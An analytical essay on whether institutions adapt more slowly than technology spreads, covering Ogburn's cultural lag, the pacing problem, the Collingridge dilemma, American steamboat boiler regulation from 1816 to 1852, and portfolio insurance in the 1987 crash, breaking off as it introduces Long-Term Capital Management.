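# Whether society adapts more slowly than technology is invented: the record from steam boilers to self-improving AI

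## The claim that invention outruns the ability to manage its risks

For at least a century, sociologists, lawyers and economists have argued that new technologies spread faster than societies learn to manage their dangers. Sociologists call this cultural lag, and lawyers call it the pacing problem. If the claim holds in general, a society that wants fewer disasters has to slow invention or make its institutions adapt faster. The question has become more pressing now that companies use AI to help build more capable AI. But people usually support the claim by citing a recent catastrophe, which may have had causes other than the speed of invention.

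In June 2010, Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in Project Syndicate that innovation was accelerating and seemed to be leaving regulators unable to deal with its risks, let alone anticipate them. His article, *The BP Oil Spill's Lessons for Regulation*, appeared while oil was still escaping from BP's damaged well in the Gulf of Mexico and less than two years after the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. He thought the spill and the crisis had three features in common: the promise of innovation, a complexity that nobody could fathom, and a lack of transparency. For the ocean, he cited scientists' estimate that people know only a very small fraction of what goes on in the depths. He also pointed to lobbying, writing that rich and well-connected industries put enormous pressure on even the sturdiest systems of government,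 and noted that President Obama had proposed a large expansion of offshore drilling just before the well blew out.

Rogoff (2010), in *BP oil spills regulation lessons all over*, the *China Daily* version of the same column, extended the worry to nanotechnology and artificial organisms. These carry what economists call tail risk, a very small chance of a very large disaster. He found financial crises "almost comforting by comparison", since societies have lived through bubbles and bank failures for centuries. He also conceded that economists know little about how to adapt regulation to a system whose risks keep changing. He therefore expected rules to keep overshooting as well as undershooting, a more careful position than the claim that regulators are always behind.

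Rogoff's column gives two explanations without separating them. Complexity and opacity could prevent anyone from foreseeing a disaster, and lobbying could make someone who did foresee it lose the argument. The financial crisis is awkward for the first explanation, because if banking crises are centuries old, regulators before 2008 had precedents. About a week later, O'Driscoll (2010), in *The Gulf Spill, the Financial Crisis and Government Failure*, instead took the spill and the crisis as evidence of the failings of big government and the limits of centralized regulation. Both readings fit the two disasters, so these cases don't show which is right.

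### Earlier versions

The American sociologist William Ogburn wrote his 1911 doctoral thesis on child labor legislation and, as *Sociology and Scientism* recounts, introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn distinguished material culture (houses, machines, raw materials) from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to their material conditions. When those conditions change, the adaptive culture usually changes later, and in between people live under old rules that no longer fit. Ogburn tried to measure this delay by counting the years between the date when conditions changed and the date when the rule changed.

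Ogburn's worked example was compensation for workplace injuries. Under the common law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue the employer and show fault. Ogburn thought this was reasonable for farms and small workshops, where accidents were few. Then machine industry grew, and from about 1840 employers developed three defenses: that the worker had accepted the job's ordinary risks by taking it, that the worker's carelessness had contributed to the accident, or that a fellow worker had caused it. Workers' compensation laws replaced the lawsuit with a nearly automatic payment. By his count, no American state had such a law in force before 1910, but 22 did by 1915 and 42 by 1921.

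The starting date was harder to set because Ogburn had no accident statistics for the nineteenth century. He took a death rate calculated for 1913, about one per thousand men in industrial work each year, and applied it to the roughly 3.5 million men whom the 1870 census had found in such work. That gave 3,500 deaths in 1870 and about 100,000 injuries that kept a man from work for four weeks or more. From this he judged that the country had needed compensation laws since sometime between 1850 and 1870, and he put the lag at about half a century. At the same rate, some 300,000 men would have died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. Ogburn admitted that the true rate in the earlier years might have been higher or lower.

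Ogburn attributed the delay to a conflict of interest. Workers suffered the injuries, but legislatures that represented everyone had to pass the laws, and reforms of this kind cost money that tends to come from wealthier classes. He ruled out the possibility that Americans had simply not thought of the remedy, because Germany had had a compensation plan since 1884. If the count starts in that year, Americans had a working model to follow for about thirty years of Ogburn's half-century. The founding example of cultural lag is therefore largely an example of people declining to act on what they knew.

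Ogburn did not claim that lag was a universal law. He accepted that a society with enough planning, prediction and control might adapt before a change or along with it, but he expected lags to accumulate if material change kept accelerating. Critics replied that identifying a lag was subjective, since somebody has to decide when a society should have changed its rules. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea fared, attributes its long life partly to this subjectivity, which let scholars take sides on social questions while appearing only to measure. The same criticism can be made of anyone who dates a lag today.

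David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) focuses on why the delay is so hard to avoid. To escape a technology's bad effects, people must know what those effects are while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this tends not to happen. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives one reason: people and institutions adjust their behavior around a technology, and those who come to depend on it then resist attempts to control it.

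Technology Liberation Front treats the Collingridge dilemma as more or less another name for the pacing problem, but the two seem better kept apart. The pacing problem is about relative speed, and a legislature that worked twice as fast would ease it. The Collingridge dilemma would remain even for a slow technology if its harms appeared only after users had come to depend on it. It may also be less strict than the word "dilemma" implies, and *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it is not a dilemma at all. Knowledge and control both come in degrees, so there could be a middle period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily. One can check in a particular case whether such a period existed and whether anyone used it.

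The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, in *Ingenuity Theory*, an address to the Royal Society of London, recast the problem as one of demand and supply. By ingenuity he means sets of instructions for arranging the physical and social world so that people reach their goals. Technical ingenuity produces laptops and cars. Social ingenuity produces courts, markets and parliaments, and he considers it the more important kind. Demand for both rises as the systems people depend on become more complex, run faster and become more prone to sudden shifts. Supply depends on human brains, on science, on markets and on politics, and can fall short at any of these points. The shortfall is his "ingenuity gap". His financial example, in Homer-Dixon, in *A World That Turns Too Fast*|

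Currency trading grew from about $18 billion a day in 1977 to $1.5 trillion a day less than twenty-five years later, while the officials overseeing it worked with poor data and theories that did not describe how the system behaved.

This version of the claim is circular. Ingenuity has no unit of measurement, so an observer can infer the gap only from a failure, and then uses the gap to explain that same failure. Homer-Dixon also treats opposition by elites as a limit on the supply of ingenuity, so a reform that experts have designed but an industry has blocked counts the same as one nobody has thought of. The difference may not matter for some purposes, but it does when asking whether societies are failing to learn.

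The phrase "pacing problem" is associated with Arizona State University's Pacing Project, which led to a book with that phrase as its subtitle. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) describe two parts to the problem. First, lawmakers write rules as if circumstances will not change. In 1990, for example, Congress tied a series of increasingly strict requirements to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. The agency changed the standard in 1997, and the series of requirements no longer made sense. Second, the institutions are getting slower. Agencies must produce more and more analysis before issuing a rule, courts follow precedent, and legislatures tend to take up a subject only for brief periods, often after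 a disaster.

Marchant and colleagues, writing in 2011, quote the US Office of Technology Assessment making the same complaint in 1986. They propose remedies including laws that expire on a fixed date, mandatory periodic reviews and specialized courts. They also consider slowing the technology instead, but dismiss that as highly unlikely given the historical record, especially where a technology has economic or military value. Legal scholars have since disputed how general the problem is.

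### Four speeds

The claim that "technology moves faster than society" involves at least four speeds: how fast people invent things, how fast the inventions come into use (diffusion), how fast people learn what the hazards are, and how fast institutions respond. Whether the claim is true can depend on which two are compared.

The evidence for acceleration in Marchant and colleagues shows how easily these are confused. They report that patent applications worldwide grew by about 2% a year between 1883 and 1959 and by 7% between 2004 and 2005, which is an imperfect measure of invention. They also report that the number of internet hosts rose from 213 in 1981 to more than 541 million in 2008, which measures diffusion. Neither figure measures how quickly anyone learned about a hazard. Their evidence about the law consists of examples, which they call anecdotal, and a long list of experts who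 say the law is behind in their field. This is decent evidence that many specialists share the impression, but it does not measure the gap.

A technology can take decades to spread after it is invented. Homer-Dixon mentions fusion power, which experts once widely expected to be on sale by the end of the twentieth century but which he described as still fifty years off. An invention that stays in the laboratory can do harm, but usually not on a large scale, and institutions have time to prepare before it spreads. For most hazards, the speed of diffusion therefore matters more than the speed of invention.

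Institutional responses can also lag behind knowledge of a risk or run ahead of it. Workers' compensation lagged, even though everyone could see that machines maimed people and a remedy existed abroad. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to American food law, prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in humans or animals. Scientists soon came to think that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not update the clause until 1996. The outdated rule was too strict, whereas people usually worry about too little protection. Marchant and colleagues give silicone breast implants as an instance of law running ahead of science, because judges and juries had to rule on the implants' safety before researchers had produced adequate data. They thought that regulating nanotechnology in 2011 would have been premature for a similar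 reason.

### Three causes of delay

If a technology spread and did harm for many years before an institution reduced the harm, any of three quite different things might have happened.

- Nobody knew. The hazard was new, or hidden, or took years to appear, and no one had evidence that would have justified acting sooner.
- Some people knew and others overruled them. The warning reached someone with the power to act, who declined because of cost, lobbying, ideology or a rival interest.
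- A response came but failed. Authorities passed a rule, and it was too weak, or aimed at the wrong thing, or went unenforced.

A delay in managing a technology's risks supports the claim that we innovate faster than we learn only if people did not yet understand those risks. If engineers had identified the fault and a legislature had voted down their proposal, slow learning did not cause the delay. Saying that a society has learned something only once its institutions act on it would make the claim true by definition, since any delay would then count as a failure to learn. It would also obscure the fact that the two kinds of delay may need different remedies. More research helps with ignorance, but it does little when an industry already has the research and dislikes it. Changes to liability or lobbying rules might do more in that case.

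Responses to a technology's risks can fail for different reasons. If a rule failed because there were too few inspectors or the penalties were too small, the problem was enforcement or politics. But a rule that failed because its drafters misunderstood why the accidents happened should be counted as a case of ignorance.

Sorting these cases is difficult for two reasons. First, after a disaster it is nearly always possible to find someone who predicted it, but much harder to find all the people who were equally confident about disasters that never came. An official who waits for better evidence because there are many conflicting warnings is different from one who gives in to a lobby. Second, ignorance can be convenient. The deep ocean is naturally hard to observe, but a company's books are hidden because someone wants them hidden, and a regulator who could have asked about them and did not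 has a weaker claim to ignorance.

### Five dates

Five dates make it possible to compare cases as different as steamboat boilers and deepwater wells:

1. First large-scale use: the technology is in ordinary service, as distinct from a prototype or a trial.
2. First credible warning: someone with relevant evidence describes the hazard to people who could do something about it.
3. First disaster: the technology causes harm too large for the public to regard as routine.
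4. First binding rule: a government or other authority imposes a requirement that it can enforce. A voluntary code does not count.
5. Measured fall in harm: deaths, losses or spills go down in some actual count, preferably relative to how much people use the technology.

The adaptation lag is the time from large-scale use to a measured fall in harm. The intervals within it help show its cause. A long stretch of use with no warning, ending in a disaster that surprised the experts, points to ignorance. A long stretch between a warning and a rule may point to refusal. If years pass between the rule and any fall in harm, the response probably failed at first. The events can come in a different order, and some cases lack one of them. In Ogburn's example, industrial injuries came mostly a few at a time, with no first disaster. But the accident rate in a group of iron and steel plants did drop by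 about half between 1912 and 1917, as the compensation laws spread. Ogburn noted that the laws were not the only cause.

The most direct evidence against the claim would be that credible warnings usually came well before the disasters, with a workable remedy already known. The claim would also be weaker if fast-moving technologies had lags no longer than slow ones, because the speed of innovation would then not explain the delay. Technologies that spread quickly and became safer as they spread would show that the lag is avoidable, though not that avoiding it is common. The stronger claim, that the gap is widening, requires evidence that lags have grown longer over time, or at least that lags of the same length have become more harmful. A handful of cases cannot establish such a trend, particularly when people remember most of them because they went badly.

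## Exploding boilers on American steamboats, 1816 to 1852

Congress passed its first safety regulation because steamboat boilers kept exploding. Robert Fulton opened a commercial steamboat service on the Hudson in 1807, and by the early 1820s steamboats were the main way to move settlers and freight through the Mississippi and Ohio valleys. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that traffic on these western rivers grew from about 50 million person-miles (one passenger or crew member carried one mile) in 1825 to 2 billion in 1852.

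Western boats needed engines powerful enough to push against fast currents and light enough for shallow water. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, puts the steam pressure on eastern boats at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch. Western boats ran at 50 to 125 pounds at first and at more than 200 by the mid-1850s. The first deadly explosion came in June 1816, aboard the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and 45 in the rest of the country, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology.

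### Why the boilers burst

A typical western boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Two flues carried hot gas from the fire through the water inside. As long as water covered the flues, their metal stayed close to the water's temperature. If the level dropped, the fire could heat the bare iron until it glowed and lost much of its strength, and the flue could then fail at a pressure the boiler had previously held safely. Once the shell opened, water far above its normal boiling point flashed into steam. According to Bernhardt, a cubic foot of such water at 60 to 70 pounds of pressure held as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

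The water level in the boilers usually dropped at a landing. The pump that fed them ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, but engineers kept the fires burning to avoid raising steam again. Passengers also crowded to one side, which tilted the boat, and water ran through the connecting pipes from the higher boilers into the lower ones. Engineers checked the level by opening small taps called gauge cocks. In a report of March 1840, the Senate Committee on Commerce warned that foaming water could throw these readings off by up to six inches. The committee also cited British figures in which 19 of 23 explosions had happened while the vessel was stopped or just as its engines started.

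The committee had heard that one iron plate might be seven or eight times as strong as another that was equally thick and looked just as good. Builders forced rivets through holes that did not line up, which left weak points no inspector could see, and crews neglected to clean out the mud and salt left by river and sea water. The safety valve, a weighted lid that lifts when the pressure gets too high, protected the boiler only if it was large enough and free to move. Engineers sometimes loaded it with extra weight because they overestimated the boiler's strength. A similar accident had happened in England before any American steamboat ran. In 1803, a high-pressure boiler at Greenwich exploded after the boy trained to run the engine went off to catch eels and a laborer stopped the engine without releasing the valve, according to a history of steam power quoted in *Why programs fail and get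 hacked* (2005).

Steamboat men knew from experience that boilers tended to explode when the water was low, but they disagreed about why. Some thought that hot iron split water into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. Others blamed "surcharged" steam, which grew so much hotter than the water beneath it that any water splashing into it would instantly become high-pressure vapor. Many on the western rivers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. An engineer who feared surcharged steam had a reason not to pump water into a boiler that was running low, and one who feared only sudden jumps in pressure could ignore a slow rise.

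### The Franklin Institute experiments

Philadelphia craftsmen and scientists founded the Franklin Institute in 1824 to promote the mechanical arts. In 1827 it offered a silver medal for a way to make boilers less likely to explode, but nobody won it. In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis, killing perhaps sixty people. Congress told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate, but steamboat owners refused to help his agents. The Institute had set up a committee to study explosions but thought it could afford only questionnaires. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who supervised them, estimated the cost at about $1,500. Historians regard the payment as the first federal grant for scientific research.

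The committee built a small glass boiler, so its members could watch the water, and an iron one a foot across and three feet long, set in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers and a gauge to compare the true water level with the indicated one. When the members injected water into hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more. The surcharged-steam theory had predicted the opposite. The members also found that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. In a quarry outside Philadelphia, they burst test boilers by raising the pressure gradually, which disproved the belief that only a sudden increase was dangerous.

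They also tested the fusible plugs that French law required on steamboats. These were pieces of alloy meant to melt at a set temperature and let steam escape or sound an alarm. They found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy and made it unreliable, and Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube. A separate group under Walter Johnson, a Philadelphia chemist, built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

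The Institute sent Congress its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. It proposed a law that would require boilers to be inspected and certified, set minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalize anyone who broke the rules.

This knowledge was slow to reach people on the rivers. The report on explosions was serialized in the Institute's journal, but only 500 separate copies were printed. Four years later the Senate committee still attributed western explosions to surcharged steam. Langlois and colleagues think popular understanding improved around 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report that ran to 10,000 copies. As late as 1872, according to the archive *Boiler Explosions*, a trade magazine published a rebuttal of a theory of "explosive electricity".

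### The acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress showed little interest in the Institute's proposal. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House did not act until April, when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Estimates of the death toll range from 120 to more than 180.

Under the act of 1838, federal district judges appointed the inspectors (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). Boat owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months and paid the inspector $5 each time, his only income from the work. The act set no standard for boilers and did not require a pressure test. The Senate committee found that some inspectors had issued certificates without going aboard, and that the law provided no punishment for this, not even dismissal. Congress relied more on deterrence. Crew members whose negligence killed someone could be charged with manslaughter, and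 in a lawsuit the explosion counted as evidence of the owner's negligence. But few victims sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages.

One provision of the act may have been dangerous. It required crews to open the safety valve when the boat stopped, and the Senate committee objected that letting out steam without pumping in water would further lower the water level in the boiler. The committee relied partly on the discredited theory, but this objection was sound.

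The law that the U.S. Congress passed on August 30, 1852, was far more specific. Inspectors had to test every boiler with water each year, raising the pressure in high-pressure boilers to one and a half times the working limit. That limit was 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler of the common western size. The pumps had to keep water at least four inches above the flues whether or not the boat was moving, and inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. Manufacturers had to stamp boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Engineers needed a license, which inspectors renewed each year and could revoke. Anyone who deliberately weighed down a safety valve faced a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison. Nine supervising inspectors, each paid $1,500 a year, oversaw the local ones.

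### Deaths before and after

Nobody kept a complete count. The Senate committee's 1840 report listed 103 explosions and 886 deaths. A steamboat captain, Thomas Haldeman, counted 233 explosions and 2,563 deaths between 1818 and 1848, which Bernhardt considers slightly exaggerated. The historian Louis Hunter estimated about 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. None of these totals is adjusted for how much people traveled.

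Langlois and colleagues corrected for traffic on the western rivers, using data Denault had assembled from shipping directories. The following rates pool their yearly figures and cover only boiler explosions.

| Period | Deaths per year | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before either act | about 50 | 22 |
| 1839–1852, under the 1838 act | about 111 | 9 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 act | about 72 | 3 |

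In 1838, which the table omits, about 282 people died, or 47 per 100 million person-miles. Annual deaths more than doubled under the first act, and newspaper readers of the 1840s would have seen only that increase. But traffic grew so much faster than deaths that the risk to each traveler fell by more than half.

The best-known history of the subject, John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), describes an unregulated system that failed until the federal government stepped in. Langlois and colleagues dispute this. They found no detectable effect of the 1838 act in their statistical analysis, and found that boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s as builders and crews improved their methods. They do credit the 1852 act with reducing explosions, and calculate that if the earlier trend had continued, the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 would have averaged two to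 three times the actual rate.

Their figures may support the 1852 act more strongly than they acknowledge. The death rate rose from about 8 per 100 million person-miles in 1839–1843 to about 10 in 1847–1851, so the earlier improvement seems to have stalled. The explosion rate fell by only about an eighth between those two periods, then by roughly three-quarters in the five years after the act took effect. But other changes came at nearly the same time. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and in the years just before the act many boats adopted the "doctor", a separate pump that kept feeding the boilers while the boat was stopped. The act also hastened the spread of steam gauges, and its feed-water rule favored pumps like the doctor, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the law from the effect of the equipment. Denault's own 1993 thesis, as Bernhardt reports it, did not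 find that inspection had lowered the death rate and gave more credit to federal research on the strength of boiler materials.

Travelers could not easily see the improvement. Scientific American complained in *Steamboat Accidents* that a great number of accidents had happened since the law took effect on January 1, 1853. Yet only about ten people died in boiler explosions on the western rivers that year, the lowest rate in the series.

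Some of the new regulation also worked badly. By 1855 the Treasury had put the Evans safety guard, a device built around a fusible alloy, on hundreds of boats. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances", and by the early 1860s inspectors had quietly stopped requiring them. A worse failure came in April 1865, when the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,000 people, mostly Union soldiers returning from prison camps, although its certificate allowed 376. Estimates of the dead range from about 1,100 to 1,800. The 1852 act prohibited carrying more passengers than the certificate allowed, but the penalty was the fare plus ten dollars for each extra passenger, and someone had to sue to collect it.

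### Boilers on land

The 1852 act covered passenger steamers but not factory boilers. In Britain, factory owners began to organize their own inspections. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in 1855, encouraged voluntary inspections but attracted few members, according to History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology*. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling insurance together with inspection in 1866.

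The Senate committee had complained in 1840 that insurance reduced an owner's risk without reducing the public's. An insurer that inspects boilers can refuse to cover a bad one, and it has a reason to be careful because it loses money if it misses a defect. But owners could still choose to go without insurance. *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, lists 170 American explosions and 259 deaths for 1880, and 198 explosions for 1887. The number of boilers in use was growing, so we can't tell from these totals whether the average boiler had become safer, but explosions were still a large problem after twenty years of private inspection.

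In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a standard code for building boilers. It became binding where states and cities wrote it into law, so on land, too, the engineers' expertise came to depend on government enforcement.

### What caused the delay

The measures that Congress adopted in 1852 had been proposed before. In 1817, after the first explosions, the Philadelphia city council appointed a committee to consult scientific experts. The committee could not determine why boilers exploded, but it recommended pressure tests and two safety valves on each boiler, one of them locked. The tests were useful even without agreement on the cause, since a boiler that fails when filled with cold water under pressure is unsafe. The council sent the committee's proposals to the Pennsylvania legislature, which ignored them. By 1840 American legislators could also study the French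 rules, which the Senate committee credited with keeping accidents in France comparatively rare.

Doubts about federal power held Congress back, and *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper on the two acts, ranks them as the most serious obstacle. The Supreme Court had confirmed in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) that Congress could regulate commerce on navigable waters, but many members still doubted that it could interfere with private property. States did not face these doubts, and Alabama required inspections in 1826, but a state's law could not cover a voyage that crossed its border.

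Many people also argued that no owner would neglect his own boat and no engineer would risk his own life. The Senate committee replied that owners usually ran their boats through agents, who might judge their success by the dividends, and that engineers who lived with danger stopped noticing it. Owners had resisted federal investigators in 1830, but by 1852 many western owners favored a stronger law. They wanted the government to license engineers and pay for inspections, and they persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

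Ignorance was still part of the problem. Experts disagreed about what to teach engineers, which made it hard to train them properly, and some of the equipment that made boilers safer was not practical until about 1850. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have prevented more explosions than inspection did, and if so, slow learning did serious harm. But ignorance does not explain why Congress ignored the Institute's proposals for inspection standards in 1838, or why it took twelve years to respond after a Senate committee had described exactly how the first act was failing.

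The five dates are:

1. First large-scale use: about 1820, on the western rivers.
2. First credible warning: 1817, from the Philadelphia committee.
3. First disaster: 1824, when the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor, killing 13 people, and the House considered a ban on high-pressure engines. Explosions had killed people since 1816.
4. First binding rule: 1838 for the country as a whole, although Alabama had acted within its borders in 1826.
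5. Measured fall in harm: 1853, the first year of the 1852 act. The risk per mile had fallen earlier, but with no detectable help from the 1838 act.

The adaptation lag was therefore about 33 years. Ignorance about why boilers burst explains part of the delay before 1836. The delay of sixteen years between the Institute's report and the 1852 act was mainly due to a refusal to adopt known remedies, which included passing a first law too weak to enforce them.

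## Portfolio insurance, Long-Term Capital Management and unregulated swaps, 1987 to 2000

The price an investor can get depends on how many others are selling at the same time, so a precaution that protects one fund can fail when many funds adopt it. Steamboat boilers did not carry this kind of risk, because a boiler on one boat was no more likely to burst when other boats had theirs under pressure. Portfolio insurance, a trading method meant to limit losses, failed in this way in October 1987. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) got into similar trouble in 1998, while American officials were arguing over whether privately traded derivatives needed rules. Congress decided in 2000 that most of these derivatives did not need them.

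### How to copy an option

A futures contract commits two parties to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a fixed price. A call is a right to buy, and a put is a right to sell. In a swap, two parties exchange streams of payments, such as fixed interest on $10 million for interest that varies with the market. Futures trade on exchanges, where a clearinghouse guarantees each trade and collects collateral. Dealers arrange most swaps privately, or "over the counter", so each side depends on the other to pay.

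An investor who owns shares can buy puts as insurance against a fall. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, and separately Robert Merton, showed that a trader could produce an option's payoff without finding anyone to sell the option. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will cost either 110 or 90 tomorrow, and cash earns no interest. A put that gives the right to sell the share at 100 will pay either nothing or 10. A trader can copy it by borrowing half a share, selling it for 50 and adding 5 of her own money, which gives her 55 in cash. If the share rises to 110, buying back the half share costs 55 and leaves her nothing. If it falls to 90, she pays 45 and has 10 left. She has matched the put's payoffs with 5 of her own money, so the put should also cost 5, however likely anyone thinks a fall is.

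Real prices change many times a day, and the trader has to adjust her position after each change. Black, Scholes and Merton proved that the copy would be exact if she could do this continuously. Their formula for the price of a call is:

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

Here S is the share price, K the fixed price in the contract, r the interest rate and T the time remaining. N(d₁) and N(d₂) are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on those quantities and on how much the share price fluctuates. The first term is the value of the shares the trader should hold at that moment, and the second is the amount she should borrow.

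The proof assumes that the price never jumps, that trading costs nothing and that the trader's own orders do not move the price. The last assumption is reasonable for one small trader, but not for many traders following the same formula.

### A floor under a portfolio

Portfolio insurance firms offered pension funds a trading strategy that imitated a put option on the whole stock market. Their formulas came from option theory, but a simpler rule shows how the method worked. A fund with a portfolio worth 100 sets a floor of 90, and the difference of 10 is its cushion. The fund keeps five times the cushion, or 50, in stocks and the rest in cash.

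| Event | Stocks | Cash | Total | Cushion | Target for stocks | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Stocks fall 10% | 45 | 50 | 95 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Stocks fall another 10% | 22.5 | 70 | 92.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Instead, stocks fall 25% at once | 37.5 | 50 | 87.5 | none | 0 | 37.5 |

As long as the fund can trade after each small fall, it keeps reducing its stocks and its total stays above 90. If stocks suddenly fall 20%, it loses 10, its whole cushion, and a larger fall takes it below the floor. In general, a fund that holds m times its cushion in stocks can absorb a sudden fall of up to 1/m. After a smaller fall of x, it must sell (m − 1)x of its original stock holding, so with m at 5, a 1% fall requires it to sell 4% of that holding. The fund therefore sells most when prices are already falling.

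### October 1987

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by Nicholas Brady, investigated the crash and collected estimates that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of stocks by October 1987. The amount had more than quadrupled that year. A typical program sold over 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, much like the fund in the table. Pension funds had also bought more stocks than before, because they expected the insurance to get them out of the market in time.

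Prices began to fall on Wednesday, October 14, after the government reported an unexpectedly large trade deficit and members of a House committee proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Even if portfolio insurance covered only $60 billion of stock, the low estimate, its formulas required $12 billion of sales, and the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One firm told a client to sell 70% of its remaining stocks on Monday.

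On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, far more than on the worst day of 1929. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate stocks. Their selling pushed the futures below the value of the stocks in the index. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, then bought futures and sold stocks, which spread the selling from Chicago's futures market to New York's stock market. Other traders could work out how much the insurers still had to sell, and they sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

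That day the insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock, over 40% of the volume excluding the futures market's own dealers. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of stock in New York, out of about $21 billion traded. These sales were still a small part of the $20 billion to $30 billion in sales that their formulas required over those few days. The fund in the table would have ended Monday below its floor if it had been unable to trade until the close. Real funds could trade, but at poor prices, because the futures they relied on fell 29%.

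The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Investors had seen that stocks were easy to sell in ordinary amounts, and counted on selling far more than the market could absorb. Soros (1988), in *Brady Commission Should've Stressed Market Stability*, blamed trend-following in general, including index investing and technical analysis as well as portfolio insurance.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most of the futures traded, appointed its own committee. The committee's *Final Report* (1988) attributed part of the apparent gap between futures and stocks to delays in trading and reporting. Many stocks had not opened on Monday morning, so the published index still used Friday's prices for them, which made the futures look cheaper relative to stocks than they were. The task force accepted this explanation for the first hour of trading.

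Some of the task force's figures also weaken the case against the insurers. Among the large institutions it tracked in New York on Monday, mutual funds sold $2.2 billion of stock and portfolio insurers sold $1.7 billion. London's market was down 10% by midday, before New York opened, though investors there were partly catching up with New York's losses because a storm had closed London on Friday.

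The best evidence against the programs comes from Tuesday. At 12:15 p.m. the futures exchange suspended trading, which cut most of the insurers off from the market, and the Dow gained 125 points in the next 45 minutes. After the exchange reopened, the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The insurers' absence may not explain the whole rebound, because the halt also removed an alarming price signal and several companies had begun to announce share buybacks. Portfolio insurance probably did not start the decline, but it seems to have made it considerably faster and deeper.

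### Circuit breakers

The task force's recommendations included circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a large fall. In October 1988 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock exchanges, approved a one-hour halt if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, about 12% at the time, and a two-hour halt if it fell 400 points. The futures exchanges adopted matching halts.

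A threshold fixed in points becomes stricter as the index rises. The New York Stock Exchange had raised its thresholds to 350 and 550 points by October 27, 1997, when a market fall first triggered the halts. By then a fall of only about 7% was enough to end trading for the day. The exchange switched to percentages in 1998. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* gives the current triggers as falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 index.

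A trading halt gives buyers time to appear, but people may rush to sell if they expect one. On October 19, the Dow was already sliding in the early afternoon, and it fell another 100 points after reports spread that the New York exchange might close.

In March 1988 the White House also set up the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. Its members were the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets. The *Statement by Marlin Fitzwater* (1988), from the president's spokesman, called for "further, closely coordinated work". Ten years later the group investigated LTCM.

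### Long-Term Capital Management

LTCM opened in early 1994 with Scholes and Merton among its partners. Many of its positions were convergence trades. Two government bonds that mature within months of each other should cost nearly the same, but investors often pay a little more for the newer one because it is easier to sell. A fund can buy the cheaper bond, borrow the more expensive one and sell it, and wait for the prices to converge. It makes money if the gap closes, whether bond prices overall rise or fall. Because the gaps were small, LTCM had to borrow heavily to earn much from them.

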